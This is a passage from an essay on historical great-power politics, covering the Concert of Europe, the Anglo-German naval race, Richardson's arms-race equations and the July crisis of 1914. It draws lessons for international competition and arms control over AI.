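In the earlier river example, each state gets 3 if both show restraint, 1 if both reinforce, and 4 if it reinforces alone. Suppose the two states play repeatedly, and one betrayal ends all cooperation. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, so restraint is rational if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Now suppose a ruinous war has cut the payoff for mutual reinforcement to −6 and the payoff for reinforcing alone to 3.5. Restraint is then rational even if the chance of another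 round is only one in nineteen. As memories of the war fade, the payoffs return to normal and the concert decays.

Jervis finds only three concerts in modern history, each after a war of this kind, and the two that followed the world wars lasted about a year. Slantchev objects that the wars that ended in 1648, 1763 and 1918 did not stop governments from using force. Jervis can partly explain 1918, since the United States and Russia dropped out of the winning coalition. But a single lasting concert is weak evidence for a theory.

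Slantchev argues that the territorial settlement was self-enforcing, because for any land a power might try to take, some group of states had both a reason to resist and the strength to do it. Britain and Russia, the two strongest powers, already had most of what they wanted. His explanation doesn't require any change in what states wanted. He says it would be wrong if, for example, Britain or Russia had tried to redraw the map of Europe, or if France or Prussia had made gains that nobody opposed.

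Rendall defends a version of defensive realism, the theory that states mainly seek security and that bids for domination usually fail because they provoke hostile coalitions. He agrees that fear of opposition restrained the powers, but he thinks they were unusually easy to restrain because their rulers were cautious, worried about unrest at home and mostly content with what they had.

Korina Kagan doubts that the Concert did much to restrain states. In her article on the Ottoman crises of 1821 to 1841, she calls it a "myth". Lascurettes places her among the sceptics who think the Concert either never existed or was mostly high-minded talk.

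Private papers are better evidence than public statements of whether fear or principle held a government back, because a government would talk about the peace of Europe in either case. The most useful papers come from times when a state could have expanded without immediate resistance, as Russia could in 1829. Rendall found that Nicholas and his foreign minister, Nesselrode, did not expect Britain or France to fight for Constantinople. They stopped because they preferred a weak neighbour to whatever might replace it, had no great wish for more territory, and feared that the other powers would eventually combine against them.

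These papers count against the idea that only an immediate threat could stop Russia. They do not show that the Concert's rules stopped it, so Kagan could accept them with little change to the argument. The evidence from 1821 supports Schroeder more strongly. According to an internal report written for Nicholas in 1826, Alexander had held back partly because he feared damaging his relations with the other powers and weakening the guarantees of the general peace.

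In two other crises, deterrence explains more. Nesselrode's papers from 1830 show that Russia wanted allied agreement over Belgium largely because it would need British help if France fought. In 1840 the other four powers ordered the ruler of Egypt, a French client, out of northern Syria. They made the agreement without France and told the French two days later, contrary to the habit of sparing a great power's pride. France armed and threatened, but Louis-Philippe would not risk fighting four powers and dismissed his prime minister.

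The Crimean War is hard to explain by power alone because, as Rendall points out, no great shift in power came before it. Slantchev could reply that the settlement had never covered the Ottoman Empire, but the great powers had managed three crises there, in 1829, 1833 and 1840, without fighting each other.

The evidence fits Rendall's account best. France and Prussia backed down mostly because they faced stronger opponents, while Russia held back partly because its rulers were satisfied. Shared rules helped at times, but there is little sign that they could have restrained a strong power that badly wanted more.

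If so, a concert of AI-armed powers would need its strongest members to stay content with their share. Even land could change in value unexpectedly. Slantchev notes that nobody in 1815 foresaw that Prussia's unwanted gains in the west would become the basis of its industry fifty years later. An agreement to divide up compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, could be out of date within a year or two if someone discovered how to do much more with less.

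### Who paid for the peace

The great powers redrew borders without consulting the people affected. They gave the old republic of Genoa to Sardinia and left Venice under Austria. When their representatives told the king of Saxony how much of his country he would lose, they said they wanted "not to have his opinion, but his consent". Poland remained divided, and Russia crushed a Polish revolt in 1831.

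Several great powers repeatedly used force against liberal movements. Austrian troops put down uprisings in Naples, Modena, Parma and the Papal States, and a French army restored the absolute power of the Spanish king. In 1849 Russia helped Austria defeat the Hungarians. Britain objected to some of these interventions but did not fight to prevent them.

Small states gained security. Lascurettes reports that no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, and Schroeder thinks small states had never been so safe from annexation by a great power. The count leaves out the free city of Cracow, which Austria annexed in 1846 with Russian and Prussian agreement and over British and French protests. A small state after 1815 was much less likely to be absorbed by its neighbours, as Poland was in the eighteenth century, but it had to accept that larger states might dictate its borders and sometimes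 its form of government.

People outside Europe got no such protection. Müller, who generally admires the Concert, says it did nothing to restrain colonial conquest. At the Berlin Conference of 1884, the powers avoided a clash over colonies by agreeing on how to divide them.

### Proposals for a new concert

Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a global concert in a March 2021 Project Syndicate commentary. Its members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together accounted for about 70 per cent of the world's economic output and military spending. Each would send a senior representative to a permanent headquarters. The group would discuss crises and look for consensus, but leave formal decisions to the United Nations and other existing bodies. Members could still act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake.

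Haass and Kupchan concede that this would mean treating illiberal governments as legitimate and giving most countries less of a voice. They think the likely alternative is a world that nobody manages. Their commentary does not mention AI, but it lists norms for cyberspace among the group's tasks.

The main objection to a new concert is that the conditions of 1815 no longer exist. Leon Hadar argues in Asia Times that the original Concert grew out of exhaustion after two decades of war and a common interest among monarchs in suppressing revolution. Today's great powers have not recently been through a ruinous war together, and they do not share an idea of what makes a government legitimate. Jervis holds that concerts form only after such wars. If he is right, Humphreys points out in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, nobody could build one to avoid a great-power war. In 2015,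 during the Ukraine crisis, Rynning argued that a European concert including Russia would compete with the Western one that already existed in NATO, and that one of the two would have to take priority.

Müller replies that the old Concert was never ideologically uniform. Britain was relatively liberal from the start, and France became so after 1830. The Belgian case supports him, since the powers reached a settlement a decade after they had quarrelled over revolutions. But even the liberal governments of the time feared radical revolution, and it is hard to name an equally strong common fear today.

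Fear of a future war might replace memories of a past one, but fear can keep rivals from fighting without stopping them from competing in almost every other way. Nuclear weapons give governments good reason to fear war. Hadar accepts that these weapons make cooperation more urgent, but he thinks they also make a concert less necessary because they already discourage great powers from attacking each other. Jervis likewise argues that nuclear weapons helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit the danger of war without forming a concert.

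Hadar would settle for regular consultation, crisis management and cooperation on particular problems. With AI, this could let governments explain an alarming deployment before others reacted to it. Limiting the weapons themselves would be much harder. Müller counts the arms race among the Concert's failures. Russia, which was powerful but technologically behind, suggested limits on armaments, and Britain led the resistance because it wanted to remain free to act overseas.

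## The Anglo-German naval race

An arms race is a rapid weapons build-up in which each side responds to the other. Germany and Britain had one over battleships from 1898 until about 1912. Germany already had one of the strongest armies in Europe. Britain had a small army and depended on its navy to bring in food and keep out invaders, so a large German fleet in the North Sea threatened Britain's survival, whatever Germany intended to do with it.

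### The Navy Laws and the "risk" fleet

Kaiser Wilhelm II put Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the German navy office in 1897. According to *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023), Tirpitz soon wrote a memorandum that made Britain the navy's main opponent but hardly explained why Britain had become a problem. He wanted 19 battleships that could fight "between Heligoland and the Thames", and the Reichstag, the German parliament, approved them in March 1898. A second law raised the number to 38 in 1900, after Britain angered the German public by detaining three German steamships during the Boer War.

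These Navy Laws fixed the size of the fleet in advance. As Tirpitz wanted, this stopped the Reichstag from trimming the programme every year, but it also let anyone in London read how many ships Germany meant to have.

Tirpitz wanted a "risk fleet" with two capital ships (the largest armoured warships) for every three British ones in the North Sea. He thought this would be enough, because Britain could then blockade the German coast only by risking losses it could not accept, and it would have to take more notice of German wishes elsewhere.

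He also foresaw a "danger zone", a period in which the fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to survive a British attack. At first he expected this period to end by 1905, but shortly before the First World War he had moved the date to 1915.

The theory depended on the British keeping many of their ships overseas to guard the empire and blockading German ports from close by. If they instead brought the ships home and closed off the North Sea from a distance, coal-fired German battleships could not stay at sea long enough to challenge them.

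Britain was slow to respond. Under its two-power standard, the Royal Navy had to be at least as strong as the next two navies combined, which at first were those of France and Russia. Much of the rise in British naval spending before 1904 therefore had little to do with Germany. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Admiral John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904, scrapped old ships and moved many of the good ones closer to home. Historians disagree about whether he was mainly preparing for Germany or mainly saving money, but either way he undermined Tirpitz's assumption that overseas commitments would keep much of the British fleet away from home waters.

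### HMS Dreadnought

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. It had ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four heavy guns, and its turbines drove it at 21 knots, several knots faster than its predecessors. It cost only £181,000 more than the ship before it. Navies soon used its name for all such battleships and judged each other by how many dreadnoughts they had.

The dreadnought design devalued every older battleship, and Britain had the most to lose. In 1898 it had 39 first-rate capital ships and Germany had eight. By Skold's count, Britain's lead over Germany from 1906 to 1915 averaged only about 1.7 to 1.

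*Dreadnought* put Britain's existing lead at risk, but other navies were working on similar ships, and it disrupted Tirpitz's plans so badly that he nearly resigned. He had to stop and redesign his ships, each now expected to cost twice as much. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts, because the new ships were too big for it. German yards normally took 42 months to build a battleship, or 35 in a hurry, while the British had built *Dreadnought* in about a year.

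Britain's older ships kept some of their value. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, told parliament in 1912 that if every dreadnought in the world sank that night, Britain's naval superiority would increase.

Tirpitz obtained amendments to the Navy Laws in 1906 and 1908 that let him start four of the new ships a year and replace old ones sooner. By 1920 Germany was to have 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers, according to Hansard (1910), the record of debates in the British parliament. Britain's Liberal government wanted money for old-age pensions and ordered only two large ships in 1908. Over the five budgets up to 1909–10, Hansard (1909) gives totals of 17 battleships and armoured cruisers for Germany and 16 for Britain.

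### The scare of 1909

In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, heard that German firms were already collecting materials for battleships that they were not supposed to begin until April 1909. The ships might therefore be finished early. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, everyone had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912, but it now seemed likely to have 17 and might even have 21, while Britain would have 18. The Spectator (1909) reported a gloomier calculation by Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, of 13 German ships to ten British ones as early as December 1910.

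The Admiralty asked for six new ships, and the ministers who wanted to save money, including Churchill, offered four. The government compromised by ordering four, with the power to order four more, and in July it decided to build all eight.

Balfour's figure was far too high. Germany had only five dreadnoughts in February 1911, according to a 1912 newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand. The official German completion dates listed in Hansard (1910) were summer 1911 for four more and 8 April 1912 for at least another two. If the yards kept to those dates, Germany had nine at the end of March 1912 and at least 11 a few weeks later. The original forecast of 13 was slightly too high or too early, but the extra four to eight ships never appeared.

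David Lloyd George, the finance minister, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and many historians have been nearly as sceptical. One informant managed a British arms company that stood to gain from more orders. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty knew this and looked for confirmation elsewhere. Its naval attachés in Berlin had toured the German yards and seen that they were growing quickly, as was the Krupp works, which made the heavy guns that took longest to build.

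Skold adds that Tirpitz really was placing contracts early, in breach of the Navy Laws, and hid this from his own chancellor. The British were right about the contracts but misjudged what would follow from them. They also overestimated how fast Germany could build. One attaché reported that six yards could each deliver a battleship in two years if told to hurry, about a third less time than Skold gives for a crash programme.

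Britain could not safely ignore the possibility that Germany was building battleships ahead of schedule, because it would have had little time to catch up once the ships were in the water. It responded by building four extra battleships, which it could afford after Lloyd George raised taxes. By 1912 Germany faced a larger British fleet than it would have if Tirpitz had kept strictly to his timetable.

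### The Haldane mission and the building holiday

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Tirpitz was preparing another amendment to the Navy Laws, and Britain wanted Germany to drop it or cut it back. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted to slow the race, but in return he asked Britain to promise neutrality if Germany had to fight a war on the continent. Britain offered only a promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, feared that anything more would wreck the understanding with France.

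The two sides were close on the number of ships. Britain was now aiming for a fleet 60 per cent larger than Germany's, or about 38 dreadnoughts to the 24 expected for Germany. Tirpitz's ratio of two German ships to three British would have allowed Britain 36. But Skold thinks Tirpitz regarded his ratio as a minimum, and he resisted negotiations that might have written it into a treaty. Bethmann Hollweg would not accept a limit without a political concession that Britain thought too great.

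Churchill tried another approach in March, in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13* (1912). He gave up the two-power standard and announced that British construction would depend on Germany's. If Germany kept to its existing naval law, which meant two new capital ships a year, Britain would build four and three in alternate years. Britain would add two ships for each one Germany added to the law, and drop a corresponding number if Germany dropped any.

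Churchill gave 1913 as an example. Germany would probably start three ships that year, and Britain would then need five. If Germany took a "holiday" and built none, Britain would build none either, and Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million. No treaty was necessary, because Britain did not ordinarily begin its ships until Germany had begun its own.

The offer of a naval holiday was clever, but it would have left Britain's lead untouched. Skold notes that it also applied only to British dockyards, so Canada and the other dominions could have kept building. Germany passed the amendment, which added three ships, and the holiday never took place. This is consistent with the history of the Baruch Plan, which suggests that states will refuse limits that freeze a rival's lead.

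Germany soon slowed its naval buildup anyway. The Reichstag had refused in 1909 to pay for the fleet with an inheritance tax, and the army now wanted more men. The navy received 66 per cent of the increase in German defence spending in 1911, 9 per cent in 1912 and 2 per cent in 1913.

Skold's figures show what the race did to both countries:

| Measure | 1898 | Eve of war |
|---|---|---|
| British capital ships for each German one | 4.9 | 1.5 (1914) |
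| British naval budget | £22.3 million | £51.6 million (1914) |
| British defence spending, share of national product | 2.2% | 3.2% (1913) |
| German defence spending, share of national product | 2.3% | 3.7% (1913) |
| British national debt, share of national product | 33.6% | 27.7% (1914) |
| German national debt, share of national product | 6.8% | 10.2% (1914) |

Popular accounts often make Britain's final lead look larger. Cartwright, in *The Anglo-German Arms Race*, says that Britain had twice as many dreadnoughts as Germany by 1914, whereas Skold's ratio is about three to two. Some of the difference may arise because Skold counts battlecruisers together with battleships. Cartwright also says that Britain spent a larger share of its output on arms than Germany in 1914, 4.9 per cent to 3.5, while Skold puts Germany ahead in 1913. Neither government calculated national product at the time,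 so all such shares are later estimates.

By Skold's count, the German fleet had reached 68 per cent of Britain's strength in capital ships by 1914. That was slightly more than the two-thirds Tirpitz had said would deter Britain, but it did not deter Britain. When war came, the Royal Navy blockaded Germany from a distance, and the German battle fleet spent most of the war in port. Tirpitz had calculated his ratio for a close blockade, which the British no longer intended to attempt.

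### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, later tried to describe arms races mathematically. Let x be one state's armaments and y its rival's, and let x' and y' be the rates at which they grow:

x' = ky − ax + g

y' = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The numbers a and b measure how much the burden of its existing arms holds each state back. The numbers g and h stand for motives that would remain if the rival had no arms, such as ambition or an old grievance.

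The race settles down if ab is greater than kl. Suppose the first state acquires one extra unit of arms. Its rival eventually adds l/b units in reply, and the first state then adds k/a units for each of those, or kl/ab units in total. If kl/ab is less than one, each round of replies is smaller than the last and the race dies away. If it is more than one, the replies keep growing.

If a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l = 0.9, the two states settle at 100 each, because at that level the pressure to arm (90 from the rival and 10 from other motives) equals the burden of 100. If k = l = 1.1 instead, the pressure at 100 each is 120 against the same burden of 100, so both keep building and would not stop at any higher level.

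In the early years, an observer could easily mistake one kind of race for the other. If both states start from nothing and time is measured in years, each has about 18 units after two years in the first race and 22 in the second. After 20 years, the figures are 86 and 639.

The condition depends on the product of the two reactions, so one state can react very strongly without causing a runaway race if the other reacts weakly. Churchill's promise to build two ships for each extra German one corresponds roughly to k = 2. If Germany's reaction is only l = 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the race settles at 50 for Britain and 20 for Germany. Something like this happened after 1912, when Britain was ready to outbuild any German increase and Germany was no longer trying very hard to compete.

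The equations leave out most of what decided the naval race. They treat arms as a quantity that only grows or shrinks, so they cannot represent the arrival of *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships count for much less. They also leave out strategy. Britain answered the German fleet partly by improving relations with France and moving ships it already owned, neither of which would show up as an increase in x. In 1909 it also reacted to ships it expected Germany to have, some of which never existed.

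The model treats finance only as a steady restraint. In practice, funding depended on particular votes in parliament, and Britain could raise new taxes in 1909 while Germany could not. Domestic politics also had odd effects. August Bebel, the leader of the German Social Democrats, privately urged the British to keep building because he feared that British weakness would tempt the Kaiser into war.

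Tirpitz designed the Navy Laws so that building would continue whatever happened from year to year, so much of the German programme looks like the constant term h rather than a reaction to Britain. We cannot settle this from the numbers alone, because two governments whose fleets grow together may be responding to each other or may simply both want more ships.

### Did the race cause the war?

If the race had led directly to war, it would most likely have done so between 1909 and 1912, when the British were most frightened. Fisher had suggested destroying the German fleet before it grew too strong, and some newspaper editors had openly discussed the idea. Tirpitz feared this kind of preventive war when he spoke of a danger zone. Britain never launched one, and the simplest explanation is that it didn't need to, because it could build more ships than Germany without increasing its debt as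 a share of output.

Skold thinks Britain had largely won the race by 1912. Relations then improved, and the two governments helped to keep wars in the Balkans from spreading. The war of 1914 began with a crisis in the Balkans, not with a dispute about ships. Cartwright points out that Austria-Hungary spent a smaller share of its output on arms than any other major European power, yet seemed the most willing to risk war, which also weakens the case for blaming arms races in general.

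The race did more harm by strengthening Britain's ties to France and Russia. Britain's agreements with them began as settlements of colonial quarrels, but German shipbuilding gave them a military purpose. British and French officers discussed how they might fight together. The French fleet took the main responsibility for the Mediterranean while the British concentrated in the North Sea, so many British ministers felt they owed France protection in the Channel. These arrangements remained after the race slowed down. When the British cabinet debated going to war in July 1914, Germany was the only enemy it considered.

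Zara Steiner and Keith Neilson, historians whom Skold discusses, doubt that this made much difference. They argue that Britain could not have stayed neutral safely, because a German victory would have left one state dominating the continent, and a French and Russian victory would have left Britain with two resentful former friends. That is a good reason to think Britain might have fought without a naval race, but it does not explain why Britain was so closely tied to France beforehand. The race probably made British entry more likely without doing much to start the war.

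### Is competition in AI an arms race?

Military and political leaders often describe competition in AI as an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that this label is wrong, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Critics raise the same objection to the nuclear analogy. The article accepts that military competition in AI is still dangerous, because governments that believe they are in a race may test too little and deploy unsafe systems, and widespread military AI could make wars faster and harder to stop.

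Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by contrast, treat arms-race dynamics as already visible. They point to smaller wars in which armed forces try out AI systems, and to the spread of lessons from those wars among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They think such wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, but are less sure that faster competition makes war between great powers more likely, partly because AI might favour defence.

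Both views can be partly right, because they concern different things. Companies build most advanced AI for paying customers and would keep building it even without foreign rivals. In Richardson's terms this is a very large g, which can produce rapid growth even when k is zero. Rapid growth is therefore poor evidence of an arms race. Better evidence would be a government enlarging a military AI programme because of what it believes a rival is doing, as Britain did when it ordered four extra battleships in 1909. Some military programmes could meet that test even if AI as a whole does not.

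Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, compare the competition between the United States and China with the naval race. They call both "indefinite" races, because there is no finishing line and a lead can always be reversed, so the aim is to be ahead at every moment. They conclude that the United States should increase its lead, because Chinese leaders who thought they had a brief advantage might be tempted to attack Taiwan.

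The count of four German dreadnoughts to Britain's two in 1908 is misleading, because Germany had not finished any by then. The numbers match the ships that each country planned to start that year. Confusing planned ships with finished ones makes the challenger look much closer to catching up than it was, and this confusion also contributed to the 1909 naval scare.

The comparison supports their advice only in part. Britain discouraged Germany by staying ahead, and the race ended without either side gaining a permanent advantage. But leaders as well as challengers may fear that their position will worsen if they wait. A leader may be tempted into preventive war, as Fisher was, and a challenger that is falling further behind may decide to act soon.

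Britain could resist that temptation partly because battleships were slow to build and hard to hide. Churchill could wait to see how many ships Germany started and still respond in time. A government competing in military AI may not be able to wait, and could end up ordering the equivalent of the extra four battleships every year.

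## Alliances, mobilisation plans and the July crisis of 1914

By 1914 German leaders worried more about the Russian army than the British navy. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia. Britain had agreements with France and Russia but had not promised to fight for either. Serbia, a small state with Russian backing, hoped to unite the South Slavs, millions of whom lived under Austro-Hungarian rule.

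On 28 June a Bosnian Serb nationalist, Gavrilo Princip, killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, in Sarajevo. Within six weeks, five of Europe's six great powers were at war.

### From Sarajevo to Britain's entry

For almost four weeks little happened in public. Austria was slow to act, partly because the Hungarian prime minister at first opposed a war. Then the crisis moved very quickly.

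| Date | What happened | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Princip killed Franz Ferdinand | Whether Austria would respond with war or diplomacy |
| 5–6 July | Germany promised Austria its full support, the "blank cheque" | Whether Austria would use it |
| 23 July | Austria gave Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to reply | Whether Serbia would accept, and whether Austria would settle for less than full acceptance |
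| 24–25 July | Russia decided to stand by Serbia and secretly began to prepare its army. Serbia accepted most of the demands, and Austria broke off relations | Whether the other powers would mediate |
| 28 July | Austria declared war on Serbia | Whether the war would stay local |
| 29 July | Russia ordered a partial mobilisation, against Austria only. Britain warned Germany that it would probably join a continental war | Whether Germany would restrain Austria |
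| 30 July | At 3 a.m. Germany told Austria to accept a negotiated solution. At 6 p.m. Russia ordered general mobilisation | Whether Germany would wait |
| 31 July | Germany gave Russia twelve hours to back down | Whether Russia would stop |
| 1 August | Germany declared war on Russia. France and Germany mobilised | Whether Germany would attack in the west |
| 3 August | Belgium refused to let German troops through, and Germany declared war on France | Whether Britain would stay out |
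| 4 August | German troops entered Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany | Whether Italy would join in, as it did in 1915 |

In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, the historian Marc Trachtenberg and colleagues debate what drove these decisions. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement. On 27 July the Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, spoke of building Austria a "golden bridge", a way out that would teach Serbia a lesson but spare its sovereign rights. It is still unclear what he was prepared to offer.

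### Why German mobilisation meant war

A government mobilised by calling up its reservists, equipping them and sending them to the frontier by train. This could multiply an army's strength in about two weeks, but the army did not have to fight. Austria and Russia kept forces ready on their common border from December 1912 to March 1913, during an earlier Balkan crisis, and then stood them down.

Germany's war plan did not allow it to wait while Russia mobilised. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, and Russia's army was huge but slow to assemble. The Schlieffen Plan therefore sent most of the German army through Belgium to defeat France before the Russians were ready. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not made the plan less likely to work.

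The German army also had to attack almost at once because of Liège, a fortified Belgian town on a vital railway line. According to *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), the army needed to capture the town's bridges and tunnels intact, which it could do only by surprise. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff in 1914, wanted to take Liège before the Belgians could fortify the gaps between its forts.

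In the nineteenth century the elder Moltke, then chief of the German general staff, proposed a limited attack on Russia and a defensive line against France, which might have confined a war to the east. Schlieffen, who later held the same post, rejected this plan because he thought the French would break through. By 1914 Germany could support Austria against Russia only by attacking France, and its route through neutral Belgium made British entry much more likely.

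On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II heard, wrongly, that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he ordered the western deployment to stop. Moltke objected that the whole army would fall into disarray.

### Russia's growing army

Russia's "Great Programme" of 1913–14 was to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years. Russia was also using French money to build railways in Poland that would bring its troops to the German border faster. The Schlieffen Plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly, so by about 1917 it might no longer work.

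The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. In May 1914 Moltke told the foreign minister, Jagow, that Germany was still a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Jagow wrote in July that he did not want a preventive war, but that "if the conflict should offer itself, we ought not to shirk it".

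The historian Stephen Schuker points out in the 2017 debate that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, but Jervis thinks they still had good reason to worry. Russia could not make a binding promise not to use the strength it would have in 1917, which is known as a commitment problem. But Germany was partly responsible for its predicament. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that it could have afforded a larger army, and that domestic politics prevented it from paying for one.

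### Chain-ganging

Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that the war spread because states could not let their allies lose. In a system of several roughly equal powers, a state may depend so heavily on an ally that it has to follow that ally into a war it would rather avoid, much as a prisoner on a chain gang follows another over a cliff. The collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone between France and Russia, and if Germany had defeated France, Russia would have been its next target.

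Christensen and Snyder add that allies are more likely to follow one another into war when governments think attack is easier than defence, because an ally might then fall within weeks unless help comes immediately and in full. When governments expect defence to win, they are more inclined to leave the fighting to others, as several did in the 1930s.

France fits this theory quite well. Russia gave France only lukewarm support in its confrontation with Germany over Morocco in 1911, and the French decided that being abandoned was a greater danger than being dragged into a Balkan war. Some French officials preferred a war that began in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré, soon to be president, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too.

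The theory of chain-ganging fits Germany less well. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that its logic is flawed and that even 1914 is not an example of it. Events of the previous year support this objection. Germany needed Austria just as much in February 1913, yet Bethmann Hollweg and Moltke both wrote to Vienna advising against an attack on Serbia, and Austria held back. In July 1914 they encouraged Austria to be firm. Bethmann Hollweg wanted a quarrel that would tie Austria to Germany, and he told his secretary that Germany could hope to win if it was fighting for Austria, "and not Austria for us".

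Russia's support for Serbia was not chain-ganging either, since losing Serbia would not have left Russia defenceless. The theory explains why a war in the east also involved France better than it explains why the war began.

### The cult of the offensive and the timetables

Van Evera blames the war on a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove with arithmetic that faster-firing weapons helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the attackers must cross open ground under ten times as much fire, while the defenders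 can shoot from cover.

This belief encouraged preventive war by making Russia's future strength look more frightening. It also encouraged pre-emption, in which a state moves first because it thinks its rival is about to. The French commander, Joffre, warned that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Sazonov seems to have thought that Russia could mobilise in secret, until the German ambassador came to his ministry with one of the red posters announcing it.

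The advantage of moving first was small. Van Evera estimates that governments detected most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within one or two days, so a state could gain at most two to four days. He concludes only that the war was pre-emptive "in some modest measure".

Fear of delay explains Russia's secret preparations better than it explains what Germany and France did. The German government may not have believed that every hour was decisive, since Bethmann Hollweg let Russia mobilise first because he wanted it to look like the aggressor. France also kept its troops ten kilometres back from the border, mainly to reassure Britain.

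In an older account, the mobilisation schedules were to blame for the war. A. J. P. Taylor called 1914 a "war by timetable", and Barbara Tuchman wrote that the schedules pulled leaders toward war as they tried to back away. Trachtenberg replies that the leaders knew the risk. The Russians would not have hidden their early measures if they had thought them harmless, and Germany warned on 29 July that it would mobilise if Russia continued.

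He also argues that the diplomacy was inseparable from the military danger. Bethmann Hollweg had thought Russia was bluffing, and he pressed Austria to negotiate only after he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation. Without the threat of war, the interrupted negotiations might never have begun.

Trachtenberg still accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut the negotiations short. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, offered to stand aside if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal. Berlin had probably heard about the Russian mobilisation before Grey drafted the message. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini thought the offer could have worked if Grey had made it six or seven days earlier.

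### Did Germany want a general war?

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany had planned the war. He relied heavily on a meeting in December 1912, at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Almost all historians have since rejected the idea that German leaders decided on war at that meeting, and in 1988 Fischer denied having made that claim. Trachtenberg adds that Fischer's evidence from July 1914 shows only that German leaders knew the war might spread. When they met on 5 July, they thought that Russia would probably stay out if Austria acted quickly.

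In the 2017 debate, the political scientist Dale Copeland defends a different version of Fischer's case, arguing that fear of Russia drove German policy. He and Trachtenberg disagree, he says, about how Germany ranked the possible outcomes. As Copeland reads him, Trachtenberg thinks Germany most wanted a local war against Serbia and preferred the status quo to a continental war. Copeland thinks Germany's first choice was a continental war with Austria on its side, and its second was a local war.

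Copeland's evidence includes Germany's shift from restraining Austria in 1913 to encouraging it in 1914, by which time Germany had completed its military build-up. He also cites Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight Russian forces. The declaration had no military purpose, but it prevented Russia and Austria from reaching a settlement. When Moltke heard that France might stay neutral, he complained that all Germany needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

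The main evidence against Copeland is the telegram of 30 July, in which Bethmann Hollweg told Austria that Germany would not let itself be dragged into a world war. He may have sent it to create a record that would put the blame on others. But early in the crisis he also told his secretary privately that a European war would overthrow everything that existed.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, agrees that Germany chose war deliberately but thinks it did so to dominate Europe, not out of fear that its enemies would move first. He argues that German leaders expected a long and bloody conflict, and Moltke's private papers support this. In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war with France alone would exhaust both peoples, and on 28 July 1914 he wrote that the coming war would ruin European civilisation for decades. Van Evera quotes the Kaiser promising his troops that they would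 be home before the leaves fell. Rulers say such things to encourage departing soldiers, so Moltke's papers are better evidence of what the leadership believed. They weaken the claim that Germany expected an easy victory, though Moltke still thought that Germany had to attack.

Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in France. General de Castelnau wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better opportunity, and a week later Poincaré feared that Germany might accept American mediation. Copeland replies that the French had come to see war as inevitable and wanted to fight it with their allies. This reply is persuasive because Russia was growing stronger every year and France had good reason to wait until 1917.

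The evidence fits a position between Trachtenberg and Copeland. Moltke wanted the war, though he also dreaded it. Bethmann Hollweg probably hoped for a local war that would split France from Russia, and accepted the risk of a larger one because he expected Germany to lose if it fought later. Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August counts against this view, but by then Russia had been mobilising for almost two days, and Bethmann Hollweg may have given up on peace.

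### What speed explains

Germany had plenty of time to consider the "blank cheque", its promise to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and Austria-Hungary took more than two weeks to act on it. More time would not have changed those decisions much, because they came from a willingness to risk war while Germany could still win.

Speed mattered most on 30 July, when only fifteen hours separated Bethmann Hollweg's telegram to Austria from Russia's general mobilisation. A few more days might have let Grey's mediation begin, although if Copeland is right, Germany would have found another way to wreck it. Years before the crisis, German generals had also built the need for speed into the Schlieffen Plan, which turned a war over Serbia into an invasion of Belgium and France.

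Slowing down machine-speed decisions would address only part of the danger among AI-armed powers. It could give diplomats time to talk, but it would do little to stop a government that expected to be weaker in three years and had decided to act before then.

### 1914 as a warning

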